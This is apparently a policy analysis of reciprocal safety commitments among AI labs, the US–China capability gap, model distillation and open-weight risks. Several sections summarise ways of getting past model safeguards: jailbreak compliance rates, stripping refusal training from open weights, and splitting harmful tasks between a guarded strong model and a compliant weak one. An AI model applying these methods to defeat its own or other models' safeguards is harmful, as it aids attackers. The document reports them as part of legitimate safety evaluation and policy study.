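| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue, all from AI | Yearly spending on AI research | "Large" in California? | Covered by Anthropic's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, a growing company | 5 × 10^25 | $600 million | $400 million | No | Yes |
| G, a laboratory with no products | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
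| H, an unusually efficient company | 8 × 10^24 | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | No | No |

G is still a frontier developer in California and has lighter duties there, such as reporting serious incidents. Neither set of rules covers H, even if its model is as dangerous as the leaders'. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing them with tests of capability.

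California's definition does not mention nationality, so a Chinese company that passed both thresholds would fit it. But the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The legal class is therefore domestic mainly because of where the government can enforce the law.

A company could borrow such a line for its own policy. OpenAI's relaxation clause, for example, could count only companies that SB 53 defines as large frontier developers. OpenAI would then have less freedom to decide after the fact who is at the frontier, and outsiders could check most of its reasoning. The clause would also ignore G and H, so carelessness by either would not lower OpenAI's floor.

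### Why the labs can't simply agree

Signing a contract would be the easiest way for a few rivals to slow down together, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess many agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But courts treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including price fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains.

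A joint promise to develop AI more slowly could count as a limit on output under antitrust law. If a court decided that restricting production was the agreement's sole purpose, a good safety argument would probably not make it legal. The firms would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

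Embedded evaluators avoid the problem because each company can hire them alone. A company also writes its reciprocal commitments alone, but their wording could still matter. Suppose A announces that it will delay its next model if B delays too, and B then announces a delay. A prosecutor might argue that A made an offer and B accepted it, even though neither signed anything. A clause about misuse filters that describes rivals by their capability would look less like a bargain over output than a clause that names B and sets a date.

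Amodei proposes that the government mediate or waive the antitrust restrictions. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Sacks also rejects the request, since each company is free to slow down by itself. He is right about the law, but that doesn't help a company that would slow down only if it were sure its rival would too. The suspicion behind the law is also reasonable, because having few firms that can easily watch one another makes both safety agreements and price-fixing cartels work.

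Legislation would avoid the difficulty because companies would be obeying the government rather than one another. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. But having all the labs under one government helps only if that government wants a slowdown, and Trump has rejected one. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

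### Outsiders who catch up

A class limited to domestic frontier labs leaves out every other developer, including those that may soon overtake its members. Suppose American labs would reach some dangerous capability in 12 months and the nearest outsider in 18. If the American labs slow to half speed, they will need 24 months, but the outsider will still get there in 18, so the capability arrives only six months later than it would have. If outsiders keep to their own pace, a domestic slowdown can never delay the capability by more than the nearest outsider's lag.

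This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, but by his own estimate of how far Chinese labs are behind, American labs acting alone could gain a year at most.

One reply is that outsiders would slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers depend partly on American progress, so the United States could regulate alone and probably keep its lead. Amodei proposes extending that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and protecting models against theft, while seeking an agreement with China.

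The objection is also weaker against some commitments than others. A company that delays a model may lose its lead to an outsider for good. A company that keeps a misuse filter an outsider lacks may lose a few customers, and it can remove the filter later if the losses grow too large. A lab could therefore count only domestic rivals in its commitments on filters and a wider group in any promise to delay.

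If Anthropic and OpenAI counted only each other, as Sacks's argument implies, other American labs such as Google, Meta and xAI could use the delay to catch up. Defining rivals by capability or legal thresholds would bring in new labs as they grew, without the regular revision that a list of names would need.

### Protecting incumbents

Many critics think a small class serves its members' interests too well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a kind of cartel of the largest companies, all of them American. It argues that Anthropic's evaluators become a competitive advantage only if the state forces rivals to pay for them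 too.

Hiring an evaluator could be expensive. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. That would be 0.4% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $500 million, the level at which the proposed rules could begin to apply. A smaller company would presumably need a cheaper evaluator, though some of the cost would not shrink with its revenue.

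The main reply to this objection is that start-ups below the thresholds would be exempt. Amodei also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he opposes weakening their existing legal liability. He wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted only to shut out competitors would have little reason to take these positions.

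If a limit on pace slows every developer by the same proportion, the leaders keep their places. But if it applies only above a certain level of capability, it restrains the leaders first and lets smaller companies catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want.

The critics have a stronger case about who does the checking. Sacks and The American Conservative both point to personal and financial ties between Anthropic and METR, the evaluator Amodei gave as his example. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But a rival whose duties depend on an evaluator's findings needs to trust that evaluator, and when the rivals are a few neighbouring companies, few experts have no ties to any of them.

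## Counting foreign developers such as DeepSeek

Even if a few neighbouring labs trust one another enough to slow down, a foreign developer that has made no such commitment may overtake them. Most foreign developers near the frontier are Chinese, so the case for counting foreign rivals is largely about China.

### The case for counting them

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, doesn't discuss reciprocal commitments, but it gives two reasons why American labs can't ignore Chinese ones.

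The first is power. Anthropic expects the countries that build the most capable AI to shape the rules for it, and fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such AI for repression and war. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws by itself. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

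Second, if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, the pressure may lead companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and governments may hesitate to regulate. A close rival can therefore weaken a careful lab's safeguards even if that lab has no relaxation clause.

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI models by 2028. They would have to stop Chinese labs from smuggling advanced chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and copying American models.

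A lead of that size could strengthen Anthropic's promise to delay when no competitor is close. If "soon" in that promise means six months, a seven-month lead would require at most one month of delay, and an 18-month lead would require up to a year.

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in these policies. The paper also doesn't work out what would happen to the lead if American labs slowed down, which a lab needs to know before it promises to wait.

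### How far behind Chinese labs are

Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding when American models first matched today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index for this purpose. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored 145 when it was released in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 three months earlier, so the Chinese model was at least three months behind.

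Epoch finds that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk uses that figure in its December 2026 analysis of a possible American slowdown, and puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the American lead.

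ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. This figure starts from research by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, and takes three steps:

1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. Going by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months.
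2. Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes.
3. Chinese labs probably gain slightly more than 6.5 months in total, because they also benefit from American work in other ways. They can buy training data more cheaply a few months after American labs do, learn from published research or steal secrets.

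ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. A developer can draft without copying the leader's outputs. For example, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

The estimate is sensitive to the first step. A sixteen-fold advantage is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months if all are worth the same. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* credited the United States with only five times China's computing power, though it compared whole countries, not top labs. On the same scale, a five-fold advantage would produce a lead of about 7.5 months, which is barely more than the observed lag and would leave little to attribute to drafting.

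Other estimates of the American lead also vary. Sacks put it at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six months and cites an estimate by the researcher Saif Khan that the gap could almost double without distillation.

These figures are all backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that a forward-looking gap measures how long the laggard will take to reach today's best performance. This gap is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips, staff and methods. But Anthropic's duties to delay depend on what a competitor will "soon" develop, so they require the forward-looking figure.

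### What a slowdown would do to the gap

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might act. The first is to limit what companies put into their research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects American labs would then lose part of their lead, but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

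On the rough scale above, American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose about 3.25 months, half of a 6.5-month lead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose the whole lead, unless Chinese labs also slowed down for lack of new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore more likely to hold under moderate limits than under severe ones.

In the second scenario, American labs keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose learning from released American models saves Chinese labs six months, and American labs hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese labs would then get new models to learn from about six months later, so the real gap may stay the same or even grow. American labs would lose some revenue, though their customers wouldn't necessarily switch to Chinese labs.

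Chinese labs could learn from leaked ideas or stolen weights even during a release delay. ChinaTalk presents both scenarios as examples, since nobody knows what form a slowdown would take.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. Homegrown capabilities come from China's own chips, talent and data. The rest come from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research. An American slowdown would affect mainly the second part.

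This changes the outcome of the earlier example, in which American labs slowed to half speed and took 24 months instead of 12 to reach a dangerous capability, while an outsider would reach it in 18. Suppose the outsider is a Chinese lab, and the part of its progress that depends on American work also slows to half speed while the rest continues as before.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American work | Chinese lab's new speed | Chinese lab arrives after | Result |
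|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18 months | It overtakes the American labs by 6 months |
| Half | 75% | 24 months | They arrive together |
| All | 50% | 36 months | It is 12 months behind |

If at least half of the Chinese lab's progress depends on American work, the slowdown delays the capability by 12 months rather than six. A lab that treats its rival's pace as fixed will therefore overestimate the downside of waiting and may end a delay too early. To apply a word like "soon", the lab should estimate when its rival would reach the capability if the lab itself waited.

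The effect has limits. ChinaTalk estimates how many months drafting saves, but not what share of Chinese progress depends on it, so we can't tell from its figures which row is right. Even in the middle row, the American labs lose their whole lead. If they stopped completely, the Chinese lab would still advance at half speed and arrive after 36 months. In practice, it might advance faster at first, while it could still learn from existing American models.

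### Accusations of copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax was responsible for roughly 13 million of them, which leaves about three million for DeepSeek and Moonshot combined.

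OpenAI and Google made similar accusations. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the three American companies considered this a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract violation. In September, Anthropic reported a much larger total of more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, including 151 million from Alibaba.

Several leading Chinese labs reject the claim that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a July meeting with American officials, The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported. The Chinese officials were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai presents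 the American companies' cooperation against distillation as an effort to curb Chinese competitors.

Experts also disagree about how much distillation helps. In one study, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. But Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that labs mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which then produces the large gains. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* considers the operations that Anthropic described in February and judges their effect to be "very mixed".

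New defences against distillation may soon help settle the question. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If drafting helps as much as ChinaTalk thinks and the defences hold, the lag should grow well beyond seven months. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the lag might reach nine months.

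But the United States has tightened its chip rules at the same time, so a larger gap won't prove that distillation was the cause. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their computing power through remote access to foreign data centres, which the new rules restrict. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of chips and other sources of income, so they are less exposed than DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. A capability filter might therefore soon exclude DeepSeek but not Alibaba, while a clause that treated "China" as one rival would not distinguish between them.

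Chinese labs also differ in how much they copy. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He reportedly argued that copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up but would make it hard to move ahead. If American labs slowed down, a lab that follows this policy would slow down less than one that distills their models.

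Distillation creates a further problem for relaxation clauses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that a developer may copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards. Suppose company A releases a model and developer D distils it into a model with no filter. Under a clause like OpenAI's, D's model could give A grounds to weaken its filter, even though A's release helped create the danger.

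### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a Chinese think tank, the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, had announced. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for security.

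Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that these commitments closely resemble the ones companies made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier, sometimes word for word, though they differ in scope. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Singer adds that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies, whose absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

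The promises have produced few public documents. Zhipu agreed in Seoul to write a safety framework, but 19 months later METR listed none from the company. Shanghai AI Lab did publish a framework. Anthropic's *2028* says that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

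A lab can have good safeguards without publishing anything about them, so outside tests are better evidence than a lab's publications. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreaking method on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also failed to refuse dangerous weapons-related requests far more often than American frontier models.

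These results cover only some models and one kind of safeguard, and Anthropic, which cites them, is a competitor. They don't show how well DeepSeek monitors its systems or whether it tests for loss of control. But they suggest that two well-known Chinese models had weak protection against misuse, even though DeepSeek had signed a safety pledge.

In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains that Chinese developers are also legally required to run many tests and submit the results before releasing a model. Companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first rules. But most of the effort goes into checking political and social content, so a company could pass with a weak filter against biological weapons.

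The clause determines whether a missing pledge or weak safeguard matters. The table compares two imaginary rivals under three rules, assuming both have models capable enough to count.

| Rule | Rival with no pledge but strong safeguards | Rival with a pledge but weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's relaxation clause | Doesn't trigger it | Can trigger it |
| Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors | Counts as careful only if Anthropic has strong evidence | Prevents the duty from applying |
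| Karnofsky's earlier escape clause | Could trigger it | Could trigger it only if it doesn't follow its pledge |

DeepSeek's lack of a published framework is not enough for OpenAI to justify lowering its safeguards, but it could keep Anthropic from ever getting the strong evidence that its matching duty requires.

### Beijing's response

Chinese officials and state media have rejected Amodei's proposal to pace AI development. The Foreign Ministry called it fearmongering, and the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. On the podcast, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. In July, President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, according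 to ChinaTalk's article *China's Mythos Moment*.

Chinese commentators see the proposal as a way to contain China. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats interviews from China's state-run Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecom expert, said the American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

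The accusation of containment has some basis. Amodei combined his proposal with a call for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and Anthropic openly wants a lead of one to two years. Ma's claim that no company will slow down is less convincing, since OpenAI paused training in September and Anthropic later delayed its next model. But a Chinese lab has little reason to promise restraint if the other side says it will use the time to get further ahead.

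Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks, by contrast, that they are most likely to succeed if the United States is far ahead. A weaker rival may be more willing to negotiate, but it may also refuse any agreement that would make its disadvantage permanent.

The two governments have begun to create a channel for such talks. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they planned to start a dialogue on AI in November. Schaefer warned that their starting points were very different. The dispute over copying has added to the friction. On 16 November, Washington announced further limits on chips, two days before a summit in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi expected to meet.

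A dialogue alone would not give a company the evidence that a matching duty requires. Schaefer also thinks that after a serious AI incident, China might restrict access to its models without sharing what happened. Foreign labs would then know that something had gone wrong, but not whether Chinese developers had fixed it.

### The race as an argument against regulation

American companies have cited Chinese competition to resist regulation since well before the current debate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind. According to the article, some people who make this argument believe it, but others want government contracts or looser rules.

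Politicians use the argument too. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard, Sacks said the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China.

Many safety rules would take little time, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists proposals that would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Having a Chinese lab six months behind is a serious objection to pausing for a year but a weak objection to running a test that takes a few weeks, whether a rule requires it or the company promises it voluntarily.

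In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington told her the United States should first get further ahead and could then slow down more comfortably, but nobody could tell her how far ahead was enough. She thinks anxiety about the US lead persists because people also count Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

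Without an agreed figure, any lead can seem too small, and developers can always cite the need to "get ahead first" as a reason not to slow down. Anthropic's policy allows this because it doesn't define a "significant" lead. If Anthropic named a figure in advance, such as nine months on Epoch's index, a new Chinese model could still end a delay, but outsiders could check whether the lead had fallen below that figure.

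## Counting developers that release open weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American lab that counts foreign rivals will usually count open-weight ones too. But attackers can download an American or French open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one. Unlike developers that keep their weights private, open-weight developers can't undo a release.

### A baseline that does not fall back

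Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never again monitor all the users, ban them or withdraw the model, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but users can often reverse it easily.

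Good refusal training therefore matters less in an open-weight model than in a closed one. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get around the safeguards.

An invented example shows how this affects a baseline. Company B sells access to a closed model, and company E publishes its weights. The last column gives an attacker's chance of building a weapon without company A's model.

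| Month | What happens | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| January | Nobody has released a dangerous model | 1% |
| March | E publishes an open-weight model | 2% |
| May | B offers a stronger closed model with no filter | 3% |
| July | B adds a filter | 2% |
| September | E stops distributing its model | 2% |

Unlike E, B can reverse the damage it did. A well-written clause could require A to restore its own filter in July if A had dropped it because of B. But if A had dropped it because of E, nothing E did later would remove A's excuse. The chance could still fall if society's defences improved, for example if synthetic DNA sellers checked their customers more carefully.

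A matching duty has a similar problem. Anthropic's applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A developer that had released the weights of such a model could hardly base that case on safeguards that anyone can remove. One release could therefore cancel the duty permanently, unless the model was safe without those safeguards.

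### How far open-weight models trail

New releases raise this baseline, but only after a delay. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

To get the four-month figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. It allowed for uncertainty by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat an older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

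Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That was higher than GPT-5's 150 from August 2025 but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November 2025. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models. The seven-month average for Chinese models must come from a different method or period, since the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

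AISI measured the lag in cyberattack skills in two ways. It gave models 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest requiring an expert with ten years' experience. It also had them attack a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
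|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the leaders. But AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

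AISI warns against applying these figures to anything other than cyberattacks. The figures also don't show whether open-weight models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI found that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight models*). Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their results don't show whether the gap has widened.

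These differences could decide who counts as a rival. If a clause counted only developers less than five months behind the leader, the best open-weight developer would count under Epoch's main measure but not under its stricter one. A company using such a cutoff would have to name the measure in advance.

### How long a safeguard keeps its value

Suppose A releases the world's strongest model in January, with a filter, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in June. Until June, the filter keeps attackers from getting help that they can't get elsewhere. After that, it still prevents as many accidents among A's own users, but it prevents less misuse because some attackers can use the open-weight model instead.

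Those five months are useful even if every attacker switches in June. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. Defences against a new pathogen may take much longer to build, so defenders might achieve less against one in the same five months.

A may also have a newer model by June. If A releases a stronger model every three months and open-weight developers stay five months behind, they will never match A's newest model before A releases the next one. A clause that required "an equally capable model" would then let A relax only on older models. OpenAI's relaxation clause isn't limited to older models in this way, because it uses fixed levels of capability.

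An open-weight model can be dangerous even if it trails the leading models. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that uses a security flaw) for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, who would have been exposed if an attacker had done the same.

### Who would really switch?

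Once an open-weight model has caught up, A might argue that its filter no longer reduces misuse. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same after a company relaxed:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know about the rival's unguarded model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable. An attacker may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one that he has never heard of, or may not realise that any model could help him.
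- **Low switching costs.** Attackers can easily move to the rival's model. This is also questionable. Switching is probably cheap in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may not be, since the user might need powerful hardware and some technical skill.
- **No complementarities.** Attackers gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely.

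Suppose 100 people would misuse A's model if it had no filter. Seventy of them know about E's equally capable model, and 42 of those (60%) can get it to work. The other 58 have no real alternative to A's model, so a perfect filter would still stop all of them. If A drops the filter, the number of attackers with a capable model rises from 42 to 100, even though A's model is no more dangerous than E's.

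Switching to open-weight models is becoming easier. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and hosting companies rent out access to larger ones. Epoch found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release. An attacker may still need to rent computing power to run the best open-weight model, but may not need to if last year's abilities are enough.

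### Combining a strong model with a weak one

The evidence against the last condition comes mainly from an experiment with models now well out of date. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired strong closed models that usually refused harmful requests with weak open-weight models that usually complied. An attacker could give the hard but harmless part of a job to the strong model and the easy but harmful part to the weak one.

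In one test, the attacker wanted code that did its job but contained a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each, for 300 cases. The strong model wrote sound code without knowing about the flaw, and the weak model then added it. To check that the gain came from combining models, the researchers also had each model try the whole task alone, both in one step and in two.

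In another test, the attacker wanted a working script for breaking into a computer. The weak model generated three harmless tasks that resembled the real one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. The table gives some of the results. Each model had two scores from working alone, and the table shows the better one.

| Goal | Weak model | Weak model alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Together |
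|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a hidden flaw | Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a hidden flaw | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

Success generally rose when the researchers used a stronger model on either side. The exact rates are less reliable, because one AI model wrote the tasks and another marked most of the answers. The researchers also did not try hard to trick the closed models into complying, which might have worked better than combining models for some tasks.

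Jones and colleagues showed that a weak open-weight model can make a well-guarded model more dangerous. Claude's refusals stayed in place throughout, so the experiment did not directly test what happens when a company relaxes its safeguards, or measure how much an attacker gains from two unguarded models. But the results do show that models can have complementary strengths, which an attacker would exploit more easily if neither model refused.

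A should therefore consider even a weak open-weight model when judging the danger of its own model, since an attacker could use the two together. A relaxation clause ignores this risk. A new open-weight release can also change the danger of A's model, which is why Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep reassessing models after release. But a weak open-weight model gives A no good reason to drop a filter, because it can't replace A's model.

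Later researchers have had to allow for such combinations. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests. They treated its biology score as an upper limit on what attackers could get from o3 by tricking it or splitting up harmful requests. This limit is a cautious assumption, not a measurement of how much such attackers would obtain.

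### How OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether the company could safely publish a model's weights. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the larger model: whether attackers could retrain it to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in dangerous areas of biology.

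To answer them, the researchers acted as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not enough to train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

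| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

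In cybersecurity, the retrained model scored below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated attacks unaided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the retrained one, so OpenAI also answered no to the second question.

That second answer depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, an outside non-profit, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. If OpenAI had decided a few weeks earlier, before these releases raised the baseline, its own model would have looked like a clearer advance.

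The comparison was also biased against OpenAI's case, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only OpenAI's model. They therefore probably underestimated what attackers could do with the others and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added. But they admit that their training data was limited and that a more skilled attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. They also relied on test scores, which don't measure how easy a model is to use. Outside experts, including METR, made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

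Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, a safeguard that might still work after the model is downloaded because an attacker would have to teach the model what it never learned. OpenAI had cut several biological datasets for gpt-oss by about half. In the tests, the researchers removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini. Halving the data had no substantial effect, though more thorough filtering might work better.

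OpenAI's reasoning was stricter than its relaxation clause, which applies to models that have already failed a fixed test for danger. OpenAI first asked whether the model failed that test, and only then whether it added much to what was already available.

Even so, Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any single large advance. They recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

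AISI's 2026 results suggest that the comparison goes out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through the 32-step network attack. AISI made no special effort to bring out the abilities of the open-weight models it tested, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker who retrained GLM-5.2, as OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss, might get further.

### Security and safety duties in Europe

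The European Code of Practice covers safety measures, such as misuse filters, in Commitment 5 and security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, in Commitment 6.

Williams and colleagues think the Code lets a company compare itself with open models on security, but they are less sure that it allows this for safety. Their doubt deserves some weight because one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in drafting the Code.

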